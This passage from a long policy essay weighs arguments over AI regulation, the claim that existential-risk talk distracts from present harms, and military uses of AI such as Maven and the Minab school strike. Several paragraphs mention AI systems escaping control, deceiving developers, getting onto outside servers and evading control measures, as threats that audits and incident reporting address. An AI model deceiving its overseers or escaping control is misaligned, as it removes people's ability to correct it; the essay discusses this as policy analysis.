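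The case for company limits is that developers know their own systems and can act within weeks. Both companies had also found reasons in 2026 to restrict their own models or interrupt their training. But the companies proposing the limits would benefit from rules that suit their own methods, and a developer that stayed outside the agreement could overtake them. Antitrust law also exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Public enforcement would reduce these problems but would lose the speed that made a private agreement attractive.

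A limit on general ability is also an imprecise way to handle dual use, because it could allow a model that helps attackers while restricting one that is excellent at designing medicines and has never helped anyone do harm.

### Policies for several possible futures

If experts disagree about where AI is heading, a government can look for measures that make sense whichever of them is right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which drew on workshops with more than 300 people, distinguishes three views of AI. On the "mirage" view, the technology is overhyped and the dangers include fraud and wasted investment. On the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but manageable, and spreads gradually through imperfect institutions. On the "autonomous power" view, present systems may lead to superhuman ones that escape control.

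Some policies help on all three views. A government with its own AI specialists can expose a fraudulent product, test a medical system and notice early signs that people are losing control of an AI system. The report recommends building that expertise first, followed by better testing, security and incident reporting for models, human control in high-risk uses, support for defenders, and preparations for when prevention fails. It also recommends that officials consider what evidence would change their minds about a proposal, and whether that evidence would arrive before it was too late to change the outcome.

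That last question shows the limits of the approach. Measures that everyone can accept usually impose little burden, and may be inadequate if the autonomous-power view is right. Stronger measures are no longer neutral between the views. The Federation of American Scientists would delay or restrict broad access to capabilities that favour attackers, which is sensible if those capabilities are very dangerous but deprives honest users of them if they aren't. The Future of Life Institute funded the report, which concentrates on the two views that take AI's power most seriously, though the authors say its conclusions are their own. Robust policies are a good place for a government to start, but they don't settle what it should do if tests begin to show alarming results.

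### The case for light regulation

Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, favour light regulation of AI and would rely on existing laws to deal with most of the harm it causes. Fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal used a chatbot, and injured customers can already sue. Adam Thierer argued more broadly in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that a society gives up the best outcomes when it bases policy on its worst fears.

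The strength of this view is that it accounts for the less visible harms of regulation. Patients who die because a licensing rule delayed a cure never learn of the delay, whereas blame is easy to assign when an unsafe model kills people. Large companies can also absorb the expense of complying more easily than smaller competitors, so a rule meant to restrain powerful developers may end up protecting them.

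However, lawsuits deter companies only from damage they can pay for, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Its incentive to be careful is a hundredth of what it should be.

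### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can remain in control of AI without drastic policies, and that its effects will take decades because organisations change slowly. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and methods around it. Similarly, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

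Slow adoption gives a society time to adjust, but an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for institutional approval. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in a second essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's unpredictable new abilities might justify extraordinary government action.

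They list three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that has not yet occurred. It burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. An intervention need not have all three, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. By this standard, a law requiring developers to report accidents is fairly ordinary. An act of Congress letting a judge block a dangerous release would be precautionary and would burden the developer, but it would not bypass ordinary lawmaking. A presidential order banning open-weight models would have all three marks.

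Dual use matters most for the second mark. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restricting developers cuts off useful access for the public to stop a few bad actors. Their main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s, US officials feared that encryption would help criminals hide. The government controlled exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the controls had lasted, they would have weakened the security of everyone who used the internet.

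The encryption precedent is a good reason not to overlook a technology's benefits, but it is less useful for judging catastrophic risks. Encryption could help people hide a plot, whereas an AI system might give them the skill they lacked to carry it out. A government can tolerate some extra undetected crime in exchange for secure banking, but it might not accept a higher chance of a pandemic for similar benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that societies have sometimes accepted new state powers, as when dynamite terrorism led to more FBI surveillance.

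Nuclear weapons are their precedent for nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by limiting who can obtain a capability. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to make. AI has no comparable bottleneck, they argue, because the main techniques are widely known and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. To keep a dangerous capability rare, a government would have to license models, then restrict open weights, and perhaps eventually control what researchers may publish. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat these controls.

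The essay favors investing in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. When worms began spreading through the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, repaired software faster and paid people who reported flaws. Nobody solved the problem by restricting computers. Tools that find flaws faster than any human have been free for years, and defenders have used them well. For biology, the essay recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. All of these measures would also help against attackers who had never used AI.

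Kapoor and Narayanan accept some restrictions. They agree that testing before release can give defenders time to prepare, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure. The disagreement is largely about how much a few months help. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 suggest that they can help a great deal. In that case nonproliferation served resilience, because withholding the methods gave banks and governments time to move to newer standards.

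### When resilience comes too late

Resilience helps only once somebody has built it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has done little, which they blame on slow procedures and too many opportunities to block a decision, and they see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking. But an official who must decide next month whether to allow a release has to consider how well hospitals are protected now. If a model can break into systems that will take two years to repair, a better policy that has not been carried out will not protect them. A temporary restriction makes more sense in that case, provided that somebody uses the time to do the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a government with a restriction in place may feel less pressure to do anything else.

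Loss of control is even harder to address through resilience. Resilience normally means absorbing a blow, learning from it and recovering, but an existential catastrophe by definition allows no recovery. Unlike a flood, a capable AI system that was resisting control might also look for weaknesses in the defences and adapt as people repaired them. Even if human defenders had the advantage in most attacks, they might not get a second chance after one failure.

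Some forms of resilience would still reduce this danger, because an uncontrolled system needs the means to cause harm as well as intelligence. Secure computers would make it harder for the system to spread, screening DNA orders would make it harder to obtain a pathogen, and smaller nuclear arsenals would leave fewer weapons for it to seize. These measures work best against a system only somewhat more capable than its opponents, and nobody knows how well they would work against a much more capable one.

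In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent and predict that humans will generally remain in control of AI. They say they are describing what they consider the median outcome, and they don't attach probabilities to the alternatives. The median outcome is a sensible basis for most economic policy, but when governments protect against disasters, they usually plan for outcomes much worse than the median. Engineers, for example, build flood walls far higher than the river reaches in an ordinary year.

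## The objection that existential risk distracts from present harms

Critics of efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe say that talk of extinction draws effort away from harms AI already causes or enables, such as discrimination, fraud and government surveillance. Whether they are right is a separate question from how likely extinction is, because a real danger can get more attention than it deserves, and people can worry about an imaginary one without neglecting other problems.

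### What extinction talk might displace

Talk of extinction could reduce the public concern, news coverage, research funding, or legislative time given to present harms, or the blame companies receive for causing them. Any of these effects could occur without the others. For example, newspapers might run fewer stories about biased hiring software in the same year that a legislature bans it.

In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the open letter calling for a pause in AI training. They had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a well-known critique of large language models. They wanted regulators to focus on exploited workers, data theft, fake media and the concentration of power, and to hold companies responsible. Later that year, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna complained in *Scientific American* that too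 many AI publications come from company laboratories or from academics with industry money. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned that treating hypothetical harms as more important than present ones redirects money and legislators' attention.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The article criticizes both sides of the dispute for tending to overlook poorer countries, including Kenya, where misinformation was doing damage before large language models existed.

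Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the academic case for this objection in a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk. They found that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics on which any future AI would depend. They also argue that resources devoted to one imagined future are "inevitably" taken from another or from a present problem. That is true only if total resources are fixed. Attention to AI of every kind grew enormously after ChatGPT's release, so existential risk and present harms could both have received more of it. Because they selected papers mainly about existential risk, their review has no data on what such papers displaced.

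### What people think after reading about extinction

The claim about public concern is the best tested. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about an AI catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

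Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about present problems or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about AI as a threat to humanity changed the average rating.

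| Rating | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

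"Not significant" here means that the change could easily be due to chance, after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested. The headlines clearly made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. On a ten-point scale in June, the rise was 0.31 and was no longer significant after the adjustment.

The only result that supports the distraction objection is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which just missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. The figures reported for June suggest that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which is small on a ten-point scale. Participants in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them.

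Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Their evidence about years of such coverage is much weaker, because each participant read five headlines once. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has limited time for hearings and must choose which dangers to cover. The experiments recorded whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the article reports only the three ratings.

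In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concludes that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is similarly cautious, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but considering the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open.

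### Extinction is a poor campaign message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) did force people to choose between campaign messages on AI. It surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, so a message could do well only by beating others.

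Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of a single message affected some of the scores. One line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the score of the mental-health theme, which would otherwise have been around the middle. Better writing might also have helped existential risk, but probably not enough to overtake jobs.

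Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, similar shares were worried about AI's effect on jobs (57%) and relationships (60%). But people tell pollsters they are concerned about many things, and when the same survey asked for the most important problems, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

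If extinction is the theme least likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, it is unlikely to divert much of the public's political energy from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to use the public's worries about jobs and children to build support for rules against catastrophe. Critics of existential risk could fairly object to this use of their concerns, but it would draw attention to those concerns rather than away from them. The test measured what people said would move them to act, not what they later did. It also took place nearly a year before extinction dominated the news in September 2026, so it is poor evidence of how people responded then.

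### News coverage before and after September 2026

The best count of news coverage comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They collected English-language articles about AI published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that described some negative effect. An article could count in several categories.

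| Subject | Share of the articles |
|---|---|
| Harms to society, such as lost jobs and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Effects on people's minds, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Even if every article that mentioned extinction had displaced a story about something else, about one story in fourteen would have been lost. The objection is stronger for environmental harms, such as AI's water and electricity use, because existential risk got almost four times as much coverage as the environment.

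The count has weaknesses. A language model sorted the harms, and when two researchers checked 1,060 of its decisions, about 15% were plainly wrong. Allaham and colleagues pooled almost three years of coverage, so the figures can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose in 2023. The count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph near the back.

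Then, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, agreed publicly that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. His post had 37 million views when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduced it the next day. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the break-in at Hugging Face and a run of mathematical breakthroughs earlier that year had already made people outside the industry uneasy, so a warning that might once have gone unnoticed spread widely.

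In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists fail to question claims about existential risk because they assume the people who build AI must know best where it is going. He describes a BBC presenter who could only express shock when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, likewise thinks the media rarely separate what Coxon knew from what he was guessing. Both criticisms are about the quality of the coverage. Nobody seems to have published a count of what the coverage displaced, so it is an open question whether there were fewer stories about present harms that autumn or just more about existential risk.

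### Money and legislation

The available evidence on funding is a handful of grants. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the statements about extinction, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Grants to Gebru's research institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work mostly on AI's present effects.

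These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they don't show what the same organisations would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Funders were giving more to AI work of all kinds. Private money for existential risk also comes largely from donors who chose the field because they fear a catastrophe, and they probably would not otherwise have paid for research on biased hiring software. Government money is more likely to involve a trade-off, since one ministry's budget may have to cover both kinds of research. Both sides can cite the new brief of Britain's AI institute, which dropped bias but included fraud and child abuse. No study appears to have traced money from one kind of research to the other.

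In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) go through the distraction objection premise by premise and find it largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against existential risk, so their choice of examples deserves some scrutiny. On legislation, they cite Executive Order 14110, which dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangerous models, and note that Governor Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes in 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047.

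The European Union's AI Act is a better test, because legislators were already writing it when the warnings arrived. The Commission's 2021 draft was about present uses such as hiring, policing and credit. By the time the Act passed in 2024, it had gained a chapter on systemic risk, along with bans on reading employees' emotions and on building face databases by scraping the internet. It also required some users of AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The new chapter therefore did not replace the old concerns, though we can't know whether negotiators would have achieved more without it.

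The Bletchley summit of 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk were about dangers from frontier models, and only one was about democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on present harms. That was a reasonable division of labour, although heads of government don't attend most of those bodies' meetings.

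Nobody has counted the hours that legislators spend on each kind of harm, so this evidence consists of examples that either side could have chosen. Arvind Narayanan, a former supporter of the objection who rejects the use of extinction forecasts in policy, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about distraction. He thought that existential risk had distracted neither the public nor the groups that lobby governments. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners had often helped each other since the 2023 executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

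### Whether companies gain from the warnings

The remaining claim is that people who talk about AI as something that might decide to kill them may forget that a company built it, sold it and could have tested it better. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that tech leaders market unreliable systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". Hoes and Gilardi did not ask whom people blame, and no other experiment seems to have done so. Coxon's warning, at least, did not excuse companies, since he accused two of them by name.

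Other critics think the motive is money. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour makes a similar argument about investors. Marcus believes the people who issue the warnings are sincere, but says that investors put in billions more with each warning, and that a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

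Investment in generative AI did rise steeply. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion for 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 amount. They think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened other people at the same time. Marcus's claim is plausible but unproven. Testing it against the simpler explanation would require finding warnings that came without a new product and checking whether investment followed.

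The most detailed case against the companies comes from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that monitors automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, begins with American cigarette makers, who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Most industries have copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to enormous future dangers, which make present ones look small and suggest that only the makers can control the technology. Official papers on AI from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 did not list societal collapse as a risk. By September 2023, von der Leyen was quoting the extinction statement to the European Parliament, and in the same speech she praised voluntary rules the companies had drawn up.

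The timing fits, but some of the connections Kayser-Bril draws are weak. Kayser-Bril treats the pause letter of March 2023 as a move by AI executives. Musk signed it, but the Future of Life Institute wrote it, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign. Kayser-Bril also connects the speech to later attempts to weaken the AI Act. The Commission's main proposal to delay parts of the Act came more than two years later, in November 2025, and the Commission defended it as a way to reduce costs for business. Companies can get weaker rules by complaining about costs, without mentioning extinction. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they followed a secret plan.

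The blogger Scott Alexander replied to these arguments in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026). He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, including many of the academics who answer surveys; that company leaders held the same views before they had companies to promote; and that such a plot would be stupid.

Alexander supports the second point with documents. One is a 62-page transcript of a discussion in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, in which Dario Amodei talked about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a dangerous race. According to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win, so he evidently did not see safety as a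 good marketing strategy.

This is strong evidence that Amodei means what he says, but it does not show that companies gain nothing from the warnings. If ten founders held ten different views of AI and investors preferred those who described it as all-powerful, the founders who succeeded could all be sincere, and the industry's message would still be the one that raises the most money. Alexander's reply is stronger against the theory that the warnings are a plot than against the theory that investors select for them.

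Kayser-Bril points out that even nuclear power companies played down the chance of an accident, and concludes that AI executives have found a new strategy. Alexander thinks the executives believe what they are saying. Alexander's explanation is simpler for people who gave up money to speak out, such as former employees who surrendered shares. For executives still selling the product, both explanations may be partly right.

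The accusations also conflict. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would ask for strict licences that only a large firm could afford, while one that wanted to escape oversight would ask for no binding rules. Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, which fits the first motive, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year, which fits the second. California's eventual law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect them from small competitors. Companies' requests to legislators are better evidence of their motives than their statements about extinction.

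None of this settles whether AI could kill everyone. A company can profit from fear of a danger that is real. Its interest is a reason to give its word less weight and to look for independent evidence. Sincerity doesn't settle the matter either, because people can honestly believe something false. Ball and Marcus are right that skill at building AI is not the same as knowledge of how wars, economies and epidemics work.

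Sceptics of existential risk can have financial interests too, so if such interests discredited a claim, they would also discredit the distraction objection. In 2023 Nick Clegg, then in charge of Meta's public affairs, argued that speculation about the future should not crowd out present problems. Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time, and rules against catastrophic misuse would have seriously hindered those releases. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

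### Measures that serve both concerns

In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that good regulation has to deal with both, and recommends a coordinated approach. If Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is right, reducing present harms would also lower existential risk directly. People who reject that hypothesis can still support many of the same measures.

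Incident reporting is the easiest measure to share between those focused on present harms and those focused on existential risk. If companies must report when their systems wrongly refuse people benefits and when a model gets onto an outside server, the same regulator can look for patterns in both kinds of report. This depends on how the law defines an incident. California's law mostly counts incidents that kill or injure someone, so it misses both the wrongful refusals and a model's escape that hurts no one. Campaigners against discrimination and those worried about loss of control would both benefit from a broader definition.

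The two kinds of campaigner agree less about outside audits. Both want auditors who are independent of the company and can see how it built and tested a system, but the audits they want involve different work. An auditor checking whether hiring software discriminates needs records of real applicants and an understanding of the employer. Finding out whether a frontier model will deceive its developer takes weeks of experiments on the model itself, preferably before release. A law could require both kinds of audit, but a regulator with money for only one team of specialists would have to choose between them.

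Liability helps more with present harms than with extreme ones, since nobody could sue after human extinction. The threat of ordinary lawsuits may still make developers generally more careful, and court evidence can expose practices that would be dangerous with a more capable system. Some precautions against one kind of harm do little against the other. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data, which may make a model fairer but would do little to stop a powerful one from escaping control.

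Restrictions on access produce sharper conflicts. Open-weight models let outside researchers look for bias without asking the developer's permission, and they let companies in poorer countries build on work they could not afford to do themselves. But the developer also can't cut off someone who is using an open-weight model to design a weapon. Checking customers' identities may stop some attackers, but it also creates records that a government could use against dissidents. People who care about both kinds of harm have to decide these cases one at a time, because a general appeal to shared interests doesn't resolve them.

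Marcus thinks the concentration of power is among the most dangerous effects of the debate. Amodei's proposed antitrust exemption might help leading developers slow down together, but it would also let a few large companies discuss how fast to release their products. A regulator could reduce that danger, though not remove it, by sitting in on the discussions and publishing what the companies agreed.

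Legislative bargains may pose the greatest threat to protections against present harms. The House draft of June 2026 combined federal rules on catastrophic risk with a three-year override of state laws on AI model development. If a state had required developers to test their models for discrimination, its residents could have lost that protection in exchange for a law about disasters that harm more than 50 people. Much would have depended on how courts interpreted "model development", because a state rule about how employers use a finished model might well have survived.

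## The objection that weapons scenarios hide military uses already under way

Some critics agree that AI's military dangers deserve attention but think governments are focusing on the wrong ones. *Mind the Gap* (2024) is by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal. They accept that AI is dual-use in the arms-control sense, but object that policymakers have reduced "dual-use" to one hypothetical danger, in which AI helps someone build CBRN weapons, while armed forces already use AI to help decide what and whom to attack.

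Khlaaf and colleagues think policy neglects the military uses known as ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), which include transcribing intercepted calls and ranking buildings for attack. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which Israel used in Gaza to select buildings and people as targets. They acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model, but see them as a warning of what happens when an army relies on error-prone predictions drawn from personal data.

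### Personal data and borrowed models

Khlaaf and colleagues begin by distinguishing AI from other software by the data its models learn from. AI's chips and programs have many ordinary uses, so a government can hardly restrict them without restricting computing in general. But developers train commercial models on data they scrape from the internet or buy from data brokers, much of it about private individuals. A company may record where someone goes to sell advertising, but an army could use the same record to find that person.

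Armed forces also adapt commercial models, often by training them further on military data. In 2024 the examples were mostly sales pitches, such as Microsoft's suggestion that OpenAI's image generator could help Pentagon computers "see" a battlefield. By 2026 the practice was well established. Anthropic's Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which the United States used to choose targets in Iran, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that the US government said in a lawsuit that it had also used Grok, Elon Musk's model, for strikes on Iran.

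Khlaaf and colleagues connect these two facts by arguing that personal data can leak from a model. Attackers can sometimes recover training data by asking a model questions, and attempts to make a model "unlearn" a record can expose the record. A commercial model could therefore link advertising data to a target list.

This is the weakest part of their argument. They give no case in which an army found a target through personal data in a commercial model's training set. An army that wants to know where people are can buy or steal the data directly, and that data would be more complete and reliable than anything a language model could reproduce. The danger is possible but hypothetical, and they criticize the CBRN scenarios for being hypothetical too.

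### Limits on computing and weights

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Khlaaf and colleagues object that almost no model reached the 10^26 threshold in 2024, and that such thresholds miss efficient models and small ones built for a single military task. For example, a model that only recognises vehicles in satellite images could fall far below both thresholds.

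They also think it is futile to restrict the release of model weights, because attackers can extract training data and parameters through a model's ordinary interface. This is an overstatement, since one of the attacks they cite recovered only part of a commercial model, whereas publishing the weights releases all of them. They are more convincing when they point out that closed commercial models are available to armed forces too. A rule against publishing weights does not stop a government from buying access from a willing seller.

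The computing threshold determines which models a rule covers, but the rule's testing requirements can also leave gaps. A large commercial model in a targeting system might well exceed 10^26 operations. Its developer would then have to report on weapons, hacking and evasion of control, but not on whether the model might mistake a school for a barracks. Legislators could keep the threshold and require developers to report on the risk of such errors too.

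Khlaaf and colleagues would instead keep personal data out of training, extend existing limits on selling Americans' data abroad to models trained on such data, and require traceability, a full record of the data and labour behind a military system. They want governments to consider building military models separately from commercial ones, partly for security, because anyone can put misleading material on a website and a model that an army later buys may learn from it. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, has said that commercial models are "not recommended for operational use cases". Separate models would reduce the danger from misleading material but, as Khlaaf and colleagues admit, would still make mistakes.

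### How safe is safe enough

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, ask how reliable a military system should have to be. Nuclear and aviation engineers use risk thresholds, levels of risk above which somebody must act. A threshold can be expressed as a Safety Integrity Level, which limits how often a protective device may fail when it is needed. At level 4, the strictest, the device may fail 0.001% to 0.01% of the times it is needed. A level 4 emergency valve that a chemical plant needs to close once a year would fail about once in 10,000 to 100,000 years.

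Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. He developed his ideas during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and West see no reason to accept lower standards because of a race with China.

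Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the vocabulary of safety engineering without its numerical standards. A traditional safety case presents evidence that a particular system meets a set threshold in a particular setting. Companies instead propose to show that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or saying how unlikely it must be. Khlaaf and West also object to judging military systems by general tests of ability, since aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs, not vehicles in general. They blame the weaker standards on talk of an arms race and of existential risk.

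The complaint about missing numbers is strong, especially for targeting, where an army could set a threshold and test it. To be 95% confident that a system misidentifies fewer than one site in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 correct identifications in a row. That is a lot of work, but an army with years of satellite pictures could do it. Developers have a better excuse for not giving a number for the risk of human extinction, because nobody can measure that risk through repeated trials.

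The public figures on Maven fall far short of such a standard. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as poor visibility. These figures are old and describe one step in a process that people are supposed to check, so they are not directly comparable with the failure rate of a valve. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a safety standard because machines fail in different and less predictable ways. But an army choosing between software and analysts still needs to compare the two, and here the comparison supports Khlaaf and West's case for caution.

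Their explanation of why standards fell is less convincing. An arms race is an obvious reason to hurry, but people usually cite existential risk as a reason to slow down. Some company leaders combine the two. Dario Amodei has warned of catastrophe and argued that the United States should keep its lead over China. The charge fits him better than it fits the Future of Life Institute, which wants to prohibit superintelligence. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised American dominance when he announced an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, and that goal does not depend on a theory about extinction.

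### The strike on Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with help from the Maven system, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Maven combines intelligence from many sources and runs on software from the American company Palantir. According to US officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, although planners may have prepared much of the list before the war.

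That morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger.

President Trump first said, without evidence, that Iran was responsible. But ProPublica notes that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and only the United States is known to have Tomahawks in this war. A preliminary US military inquiry also found that American forces carried out the attack, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

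In September a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was American and a war crime (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. In May, the admiral in charge of the campaign had told Congress only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

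According to most accounts of the internal inquiry, the intelligence was out of date. American records still listed the school as a military site. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, writes that an analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but nobody saw the note and the relevant computer systems were not connected. CNN's sources said that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were only about the age of the records and the note described what had changed at this site.

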